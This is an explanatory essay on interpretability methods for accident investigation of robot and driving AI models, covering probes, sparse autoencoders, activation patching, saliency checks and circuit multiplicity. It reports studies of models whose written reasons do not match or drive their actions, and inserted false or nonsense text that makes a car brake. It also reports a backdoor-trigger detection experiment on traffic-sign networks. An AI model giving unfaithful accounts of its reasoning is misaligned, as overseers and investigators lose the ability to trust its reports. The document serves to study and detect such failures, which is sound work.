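An altered frame should also resemble something that a camera could have recorded. If an investigator paints out a pedestrian and the network still brakes, it may be responding to the smudge left behind. NVIDIA's PilotNet networks learned to steer using image distortions that were probably too subtle for people to see, so an edit that looks convincing may still mislead. Investigators can test for this by making the same kind of edit in a part of the image that should not matter. If that edit also changes the action, the editing itself is affecting the result. A simulator can remove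 the pedestrian without leaving a smudge, but its images differ from real ones throughout, so investigators should check that the network repeats its original action on an unaltered reconstruction of the scene.

The hardest part is thinking of the right factor to change. ROCAS can vary the model, colour, position and speed of vehicles, remove buildings and plants, and change the traffic lights and the weather. It found the red truck because vehicles were among the factors it could change. It could not have found the warping in NVIDIA's videos, because nobody would have thought to include that. An investigator with no factors in mind can slide a grey square across the image and note where it changes the action. But this shows which pixels matter without showing what about them matters, and a grey square is unlike anything on a road.

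*AI Psychiatry* includes an experiment on this problem. Oygenblik and colleagues corrupted the training of traffic-sign networks so that a particular mark on an image would make them misread it, then compared two existing programs for detecting such hidden triggers. One program could only give the network inputs and observe its outputs. The other had the weights, so it could calculate what small change to an image would produce a wrong answer. The program with the weights detected the corruption every time, along with a few false alarms. The program without them missed the trigger in every corrupted network and took roughly 25 to 40 times as long. The programs also differed in other ways, so access to the weights may not explain the whole gap.

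The case against interpretability is therefore strong when investigators already have an explanation to test, and much weaker when they don't. They can also look for unsuspected causes by altering the network's internal activity instead of its input.

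## What does looking inside the network add?

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a bowl, but its gripper closes 3 cm short. The log contains the camera frames, the arm's position and the command to close. The network may have estimated that the bowl was 3 cm closer than it was, or it may have located the bowl correctly and closed the gripper too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* to argue that watching a robot shows what went wrong but not why.

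An investigator could move the bowl in the recorded image and replay the decision. If the gripper closes in the same place, the network isn't using the bowl's position. But if the gripper follows the bowl and always closes 3 cm short of it, both explanations still fit. To tell which is right, the investigator has to find out what the network had computed about the bowl when it issued the command.

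Most research on this question uses vision-language-action models. Such a network divides the camera image into patches and the instruction into words. Each layer then computes a vector of activations for each patch, word and part of the coming movement. Two models recur below. OpenVLA is a single network with seven billion weights. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language part that processes the image and instruction and a separate "action expert" that produces the movement. Researchers usually test both in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

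### Reading a fact with a probe

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular fact. Researchers record activation vectors *h* from many runs and label each one, for example by whether the gripper was near the bowl. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive when the fact is true and negative when it is false. With *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the probe classifies the activation (0.9, 0.4) as "near" because it scores 0.9, and (0.3, 0.6) as "not near" because it scores −0.5.

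Researchers test the probe on runs they did not use to fit it. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Ahmed and colleagues probed π0.5 on a physical arm that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The median AUROC in the vision-language part was 0.998. In a copy of π0.5 with untrained weights, the probes scored 0.51 in the action expert but still 0.87 in the vision-language part, because information from the image and joint readings passes through even random weights. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that training put it there or that the robot acts on it.

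Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that a network can contain information about its instructions without the robot following them. They gave π0.5 several types of instruction, including normal, empty and negated ones, and a probe of the network's internal activity identified the type with 99.3% accuracy. Yet when they told the robot not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction made no measurable difference to where the gripper ended up. Leaving the instruction empty, however, cut success on one set of tasks from 92.6% to 5.8%.

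### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only facts that somebody has labeled. Reading the activations one number at a time seldom reveals the rest, because a layer represents more facts than it has numbers, so each number mixes several. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to separate these facts without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

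The autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, the value of feature *i* is

α*ᵢ* = γ*ᵢ* · max(0, *wᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)

and the rebuilt activation is

*x̂* = *c* + Σ α*ᵢuᵢ*

Each feature has a direction *uᵢ* and a scale γ*ᵢ*, and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

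‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ α*ᵢ*

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises features for being on, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them on.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an activation of two numbers and an autoencoder with six features. At one moment the feature values are (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5). If the three active features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8), and *c* is zero, the rebuilt activation is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.1, 0.8).

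| Feature | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper about to close | 1.2 |
| 4 | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | 0 |
| 6 | Arm about to move down | 0.5 |

Here the gripper is about to close although feature 2, the feature for being near the bowl, is off. This suggests that the network triggered the gripper too early. If feature 2 had been on while the gripper was still 3 cm away, that would suggest that the network's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong.

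Real autoencoders are much larger and less tidy. For one layer of OpenVLA with 4,096 activations per position, Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, about 50 of which were on at a time. On one set of tasks, it failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the activations. Information carried only in that fifth would not show up in any feature.

### How a feature gets its name

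Training produces directions without meanings. In earlier work, a person usually looked at the moments when a feature was strongest and wrote down what they had in common. Ahmed and colleagues replaced this with a fixed rule in their method, called MIND:

1. Before examining any activations, they listed the concepts they would consider. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next".
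2. A feature could take a concept as its name if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature fired, and if the feature fired at least 5% of the time when the concept was true. It also had to fire at least 50 times. If several concepts qualified, the feature took the one it covered most fully.
3. They then tested the name on other runs, using the same thresholds. The firings had to come from at least five runs, with no more than half from any one.

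Depending on the set of tasks, 15 to 31 of OpenVLA's features for actions and 13 to 28 for states kept their names when objects started in new positions. Under the same rule, no individual neurons did, and neither did any features from an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. On π0.5 in simulation, the autoencoders found features for 42 to 53 concepts per task, while the raw activations covered 13 to 16.

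The two thresholds make a feature much more informative when it is on than when it is off. If "gripper near the bowl" fires, the gripper is probably near the bowl. But the feature could have that label even if it stayed off 95% of the time the gripper was near. This is less of a problem when several features share a concept, as they often do. Still, the diagnosis of an early closure depends on a feature being off, so an investigator would need to know how often that feature stays off when it should be on.

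### General features or memorised scenes?

How useful such a name is also depends on whether the feature responds to bowls in general or to one scene from the training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for movements and for meanings, and many others tied to particular training episodes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA.

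Swann and colleagues classify features by how many episodes they appear in, how often they switch on, how long they stay on and how strong they are. A feature that is on throughout one episode and absent from the rest looks memorised. They also found that fine-tuning on a small dataset increased memorisation, while larger datasets produced more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adopted the same four measures to compare features across robot models.

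Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low share of general features results from the method Swann and colleagues used. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations from all positions in a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder, and a person named the features without testing the names on other episodes. MIND processes each position separately and tests every name.

There is independent evidence that averaging can destroy information. Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in π0.5's action expert with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot was working. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 81.3% when the autoencoder processed each position separately, and to 3.3% when it averaged the 50 positions that represent the coming movement. Averaging made almost no difference for another model, SmolVLA, so the objection is a serious one for π0.5 but may not apply to every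 network.

Even so, the two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because Swann and colleagues counted the share of all features that are general, whereas Ahmed and colleagues mainly counted how many concepts have a general feature. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features kept their names at new starting positions, which is also fewer than one in 200. Some of the others may be general but represent something missing from the list of concepts. An investigator can work with a few dozen reliable features, as long as the failure involves something they represent.

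### Clamping a feature

Even if a feature's name fits new runs, that shows only a correlation. To test whether a feature affects the robot, researchers clamp it, holding its value fixed while the network runs. Ahmed and colleagues held each chosen feature at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached in training, then watched which way the arm moved.

On OpenVLA, clamping worked well for 12 of the 14 movements tested. The arm moved in the named direction in at most 25% of steps without the clamp and at least 92% with it. Clamping other features or adding random vectors of the same size raised the share by no more than eight percentage points. Earlier work had shown similar control by other means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports changing a physical arm's behaviour through internal directions for speed and direction of movement. In *Observing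 and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues combined linear probes with small corrections to the activations. Grant and colleagues report that this method changed which object π0.5 chose.

In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature that reliably came on when the arm was about to move in one direction, called +x. The share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, whereas clamping random features left it at 48%. Directions found by ordinary probes were also reversed, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the feature's name still identifies the quantity through which the network acts. That is reasonable for the axis of movement, but if the +x feature came on just before the arm struck somebody on that side, an investigator could not conclude that the feature had moved the arm that way.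 On this evidence, it may have reduced movement in that direction.

The clamping tests on OpenVLA covered only arm movements, not the decision to close the gripper, and all the clamping was in simulation. The tests also used extreme values, and a feature that moves the arm when held at 1.5 times its maximum may have had little effect at its actual value in a particular failure. To explain that failure, an investigator would have to reset the feature to its ordinary value and see whether the robot then succeeded.

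### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching can show which activations affect an action without requiring researchers to identify what those activations represent. Researchers record the activations in one run, copy some of them into another run at the same place in the network, and let the remaining layers compute the action. If the action changes to match the first run, the copied activations carried the information that made the two actions differ.

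Grant and colleagues extended this from a single step to a whole episode. They recorded a robot successfully doing task A, then put it in front of the scene for task B. At every time step *t*, they overwrote the activations *H* at chosen layers ℓ:

*H*(B, *t*, ℓ) ← *H*(A, *t*, ℓ)

The researchers reasoned that the robot might look for a suitable object in the new scene if the activations meant something like "pick up the cup", but would repeat the old movement if the activations encoded a path to fixed coordinates. They scored each episode by whether the robot's actions were closer to its usual actions in task A or in task B.

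| Model | Episodes | Followed task A, close calls excluded | Followed task A, close calls included | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

*Measured by the gripper's velocity, on the episodes with saved paths (2,907 for X-VLA and 180 for GR00T).

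Injecting random vectors of the same size as the copied activations stopped π0.5 from working properly but did not make it follow task A. Its actions were closer to task A in 50% of 50 episodes, the rate expected by chance, so the content of the copied activations matters. Compared with that rate, the results for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T (57.0%) look weak, and GR00T's score drops sharply when measured by gripper velocity.

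Grant and colleagues interpret the π0.5 result as evidence that the network learns movements tied to fixed locations. But they injected the activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that represent the coming movement. By then the network has almost finished computing the action, so the new scene can hardly influence it once all those positions are overwritten. When they also copied the random numbers from which π0.5 starts each movement, the network returned exactly the recorded action. One would therefore expect a figure close to 100% even from a network that normally locates the object. On SmolVLA, they could replace only part of each layer's output, so information from the new scene could still get through, which may explain much of its lower figure.

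### The displaced object on a physical arm

The trials on a physical arm also need careful interpretation. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and used two of them for the trials: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected activations from the block-stacking task while instructing the arm to move the toy, it reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected activations from the toy task while instructing it to stack the blocks, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grip it in the other eight. The arm performed the wrong task in none of the 49 trials without injection and in one of the 48 trials with random vectors.

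They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed on air or, if another block was there, picked that up. Without injection, and with the instruction for the same task, the arm reached for the object in its new position.

The 50 trials show that activations late in the action expert encode a complete movement towards particular coordinates, but not that π0.5 normally repeats a remembered position. The trials without injection are evidence against that for this arm and these objects. Better evidence for remembered positions comes from tests, cited by Grant and colleagues, that moved objects in simulation without altering the network. π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Investigators could run this kind of counterfactual test on the input by replay.

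A smaller edit near the start of the network was more informative. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then took the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler, and added it as a single direction at an early layer of the vision-language part. The robot now completed the task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction. Because the later layers still had to find the object in the current image and work out a movement, this is good evidence that the direction carries the goal.

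Grant and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a confident reach to the wrong place points to a fault in the action expert, while a robot that never commits to a movement has a fault in the vision-language part. The rule fits the faults they injected, but they did not check it against failures with a known natural cause. It also would not settle the bowl case, because a misplaced bowl and an early closure can both look like a confident reach to the wrong place.

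### Detecting a failure is easier than diagnosing it

MIND attempts to get from features to an explanation of a single failure. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the time it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has been switching. If *z* is the list of these numbers, the failure score is *s* = *w*·*z* + *w*₀, with weights fitted on successful and failed runs. Because the formula is a sum, the difference from an average successful frame splits exactly into one part per number:

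*s* − *s̄* = Σ *wⱼ*(*zⱼ* − *z̄ⱼ*)

Adding up the parts for each concept shows which concepts raised the alarm. A language model then turns the record into a short note.

The alarm works well in simulation. On π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations. MIND caught 99% of the failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On OpenVLA, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for the three sets of tasks. On a third model, LingBot-VLA, it was only 0.58 and 0.72 for the two tasks, partly because the monitor received only the opening frames and many failures came later. On the physical arm, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.60, too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little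 of the failure.

Diagnosis went much worse. For OpenVLA, the note gave the right category of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. For π0.5 in simulation, the note was right for 33% of the detected failures. On the physical arm, eight failed attempts to put the lid on the pot could be scored, and the note was right for three of them. The most common mistake was to confuse a lid the hand never grasped with one it failed to place.

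These categories mostly describe the stage at which the task failed, which a person could often see in a video. The reason for the failure should be harder to identify, and the simulator provides no correct answer to check against. Ahmed and colleagues found that 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA agreed with the record of features, and that the leading concept usually stayed near the top when they refitted the monitor. The explanations are therefore stable and faithful to the record, but the record itself may leave out the cause. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of the tasks to distinguish one failure from another.

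One of their examples resembles the missed bowl. In a failed OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl came on. The note reported that the network had decided to close the gripper five times. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are on in nearly every ordinary frame and had turned off, which reveals little about the reason. Ahmed and colleagues could have confirmed an early closure by suppressing the closing feature for a few more steps and checking whether the gripper reached the bowl, but they report no such test.

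Researchers had more success explaining single failures in a much simpler setting. *Understanding RL Vision*, published in 2020, examined a network that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network failed about one level in 200. The researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the objects that a hidden layer has recognised, to show which obstacles, enemies or coins had raised or lowered that output. They looked at a few of the failures and could usually understand them, and often the cause was the network's lack of memory. However, CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, and the researchers relied on their own judgement that they had understood the failures rather than scoring their explanations against known causes.

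### Do robot models represent their coming failure?

A network's activations might also show that a failure was coming before anything visible went wrong. That would matter after an accident, because the warning might have given time to stop the machine. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They trained a failure predictor on OpenVLA's sparse features, averaged over the previous 40 steps, and tested it on 95 held-out runs.

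Predicting failure is of little use once failure is certain, so the researchers estimated each failed run's point of no return. They restored the simulator to saved moments in the run and let the robot try four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which every attempt failed. Before that point, the predictor separated future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71.

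An alarm based on this predictor would have to trade missed failures against false alarms. At a low threshold, it warned of 88% of failures before the point of no return but also went off in 64% of successful runs. At a high threshold, false alarms fell to 14% of successful runs, but the share of failures caught in time fell to 33%.

The title asks whether the models "know" that they will fail, but the evidence does not show that they do. Rogers and colleagues used the earliest layer they could, averaged over the image. At that layer, the network has done little beyond encoding the picture. Success rates also ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so a predictor could beat chance just by recognising the harder tasks. An outside program given the same camera images might predict failure equally well.

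Individual features were more specific. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed. It typically activated when the arm was almost still beside an object it had failed to lift. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers of success or failure rather than causes. This feature would help an investigator work out when the trouble started, but a motionless arm is also visible in the log.

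### Plans that never reached the motors

The clearest example of finding a reason inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained only with rewards, with no built-in planning procedure. They probed its activations for concepts that a planner would need and found plans. They observed the plans forming, and when they altered them, the network's behaviour changed. Its method resembled a search forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal.

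Those three steps together give stronger evidence than any one of them. The probe shows that the plan is present, its development shows how the network arrives at it, and the intervention shows that the network uses it. Nobody has shown the same for a car on a road, where far more plans are possible than in a puzzle on a small grid. But knowing the car's plan would be valuable after a crash, because a crash cuts an action short. The first half second of a swerve may look the same whether the car was avoiding something or starting to overtake. A simulator could continue the drive only by guessing how everyone else would have moved, whereas a plan in the activations would already exist at the moment of impact.

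Replay could show that "do not" in an instruction made no difference to what π0.5's robot did, but it would have missed the probe's finding that the network had encoded the words and failed to act on them. Given that finding, an engineer would look for the fault in how the action expert uses the instruction rather than in how the network reads it. Similarly, changing the instruction can show that the goal affects the movement, but finding where the goal was stored required an edit inside the network.

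Investigators could combine these methods to explain the missed bowl. They would recompute the activations from the recorded frames and the weights, use a probe to read the bowl's position, and compare it with the true position. If the two differed by 3 cm, they would correct the position inside the network and let the network continue controlling the gripper in a simulator. If the gripper then reached the bowl, that would be strong evidence that the network had encoded the wrong position. If the position was already right, they would delay the closing feature instead. The individual steps exist, but none of these studies applied all of them to a robot failure that occurred naturally.

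## When do after-the-fact explanations mislead?

Few investigators can run every step of the missed-bowl test. More often, they receive a finished explanation, such as a picture of the pixels that influenced the network, a description of the parts that produced the action, or a written reason that the system generated. Researchers have devised tests for such explanations, and many plausible explanations fail them.

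### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by how strongly it influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

where *S* is the network's score for one output. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes slightly. For a network that computes *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the map is (3, −2), which is simply its weights. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, so researchers have developed methods that give cleaner pictures. One of them, guided backpropagation, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers.

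If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when somebody destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation produced the same map however many layers they randomised. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

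The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training. Guided backpropagation, applied to a crash frame, might outline the pedestrian whether or not the network had used her to choose its path.

Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Researchers now tend to treat randomisation tests as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a supplementary check but acknowledges its shortcomings.

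Another common test removes parts of the image. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them one at a time, first in order of importance and then in reverse. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly when the most important patches go first and slowly when they go last. The paper's own method scored 0.38 on this test on one large set of photographs, compared with 0.27 for an older method. But a half-blanked photograph is unlike anything the network was trained on, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on the size of the patches and what replaces them. It also cites a study that removed the highlighted features and retrained the networks, in which several methods did little better than a random ranking. Larger networks do not reliably improve the explanations, according to *Scaling Vision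 Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

### What people read into the maps

Even an accurate heat map shows only where the influential pixels are, and people supply the rest. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had drawn from heat maps of game-playing networks. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but researchers had backed only three with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score:

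- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, tunnel included, the highlighting grew or faded depending on where the tunnel ended up.
- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it random or made it count down. The network played worse to varying degrees, but the map hardly changed.
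- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to light up as they came near the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on the map.

The Breakout test is weaker than the others because it measured the highlighting rather than where the network sent the ball, so the network may still have aimed at tunnels in some positions. In the score test, the map correctly highlighted something that mattered, but it could not show how the network used it.

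Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring a network's behaviour but not for explaining it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use them mainly for exploration. This is also the best reason to use them in an accident investigation, where the hardest part of replay is thinking of the right factor to change. A heat map can highlight factors to test that few people would suspect, such as the displayed score or the grass beside Pomerleau's road.

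### One network, thousands of mechanisms

To explain a mechanism, researchers usually identify a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and describe what each part of it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one such explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit.

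Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several methods can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. These two methods always give the same answer, but only the first computes whether both inputs are true.

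Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could read the units in each circuit as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 complete accounts. They also started from two candidate methods and searched the network for places where overwriting the activations had exactly the effect that the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. The second result is more troubling, because these accounts had passed a test that intervened on the network.

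As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of accounts in the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This offers some hope for controllers, because they have to do many things.

These were toy networks, but the problem seems to persist in larger ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is discouraging for accident investigation because a controller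 may be least certain in the unusual scenes that lead to crashes.

### Would two analysts agree?

Investigators cannot list every circuit in a large network, so they run a search program, and its settings affect what it finds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran such searches to analyse how the small language model GPT-2 completes one kind of sentence. Mahale varied seven settings, using only values from published software, and 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

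Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Differences in circuit size caused part of the disagreement, but analyses that found circuits of the same size still disagreed about the location 27% of the time. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the analyses agreed more often than chance would produce. Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if one statement accounts for at least 80% of the defensible analyses, even under the loosest standard, but the most common statement accounted for 41%.

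This result comes from one model and one task. Mahale also considers an objection from earlier work that circuits made of different parts may carry out the same computation, in which case the analysts would disagree only about wording. The GPT-2 circuits did not support this objection, because their outputs agreed almost no more than expected by chance.

### When rival accounts pass the same test

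Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist in low sun. The company's expert presents a circuit in which glare prevented the network from detecting the cyclist. The family's expert presents another, in which the network detected the cyclist but gave more weight to staying in lane. Both circuits reproduce the car's path on the recorded frames, so that test gives a court no reason to prefer either account.

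As with the rival braking rules, the court need not choose between the two accounts if both lead to the same answer to its but-for question. If they predict different results for an experiment that somebody can run, the result should determine which one to accept. For example, an engineer could strengthen the network's internal signal for "cyclist". The car should then steer clear if the company's account is right, but still hold its lane if the family's is.

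Sometimes both accounts are partly right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Disabling one then changes nothing, because another takes over. This is the same problem as with the truck and the sun glare, but inside the network, so investigators have to disable the pathways together as well as separately.

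In response to their own result, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to predict and control the network's behaviour. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them. This works well for a safety board, which can recommend a repair that would succeed under either of two explanations. It helps a court less if the company is at fault under one explanation and not the other. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

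### Reasons the car writes down

Some driving models write a reason before they output a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for instance, might write that it is moving right because of a stopped truck. That sentence in the log could mislead an investigator about why the car moved. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, explains that some produce the text and the path separately from the same camera features, so the text may explain the action without having caused it. Even when the path can depend on the text, the model may learn in training to ignore the text, because going straight from image to path is easier.

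Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different kinds of information. Planning scores fell sharply without data on the car's motion and route, but changed little without the written reasoning. A model trained without images or reasoning planned at least as well as one trained with both. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. However, comparing separately trained models does not show whether any one model's planned path depends on the reasoning it writes.

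Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that directly. They edited the text that a finished model had written, fed it back, and measured how far the path moved on average. Because any change of wording might move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

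The table shows their results for three models on the same 349 recorded driving events. The second column covers only events in which the model had written that it would go left or right.

| Model | Path went the stated way | Shift when the text states a different decision | Shift when the text is missing | Shift when the cameras are blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
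| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the direction stated in its text, but the path depended more on whether there was any text than on the text's content. The meaning of the text affected Alpamayo 1.5's path, but the stated direction matched the path no more often than chance. So a match between a stated reason and an action doesn't show that the reason caused the action, and a reason that influences an action may still describe it wrongly.

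Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak because even the largest effect of changing what the text said, in Alpamayo 1.5, was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since the same edit moved the end of the model's path by about two metres, which could decide whether a car hits somebody. The left-or-right comparison may also be unfair to Alpamayo, because its reasons often concern small nudges around obstacles, and on a bend the road itself could move the end of the path further than a nudge.

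They also erased 425 objects that the models had cited as reasons and ran the models again. The new explanations never mentioned the missing objects, so the models were not simply reciting stock phrases. But the new path did not always match the new reason.

### Nonsense that slows a car

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested three models in a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, seemed more trustworthy than another because its stated intention to speed up or slow down usually matched what it did. However, the text affected ORION's driving regardless of what it meant. The researchers took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The planned path became shorter in 81.9% of steps. It became shorter in 81.4% when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and in 90.4% when they replaced the passage with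 the word "depicts" repeated, which also nearly doubled the average effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted a false reason to brake for a car ahead, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have otherwise. On another road, it failed to finish all four drives because it kept generating text about speed bumps and animals that were not there. When given text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. The false statements were therefore a but-for cause of the stops, much as Uber's wrong labels helped cause the crash in Tempe. The simulator's images differ from the real roads Alpamayo was trained on, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

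One response is to make the reasons more reliable. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during the drive whether the model's reason and path agree, which would at least warn investigators about a mismatch. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement is necessary but not enough, because a model can write a consistent account while computing its path differently. They rewarded a driving model for giving reasons that fitted the scene, each other and the path. In edited scenes with rare hazards, it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model. That is encouraging, but the same rewards could teach a model to write false reasons that are harder to detect.

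### Language models and the planted hint

Researchers have run similar tests on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a standard test. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with a hint pointing to a different option, right or wrong, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to it, the hint presumably changed its answer, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

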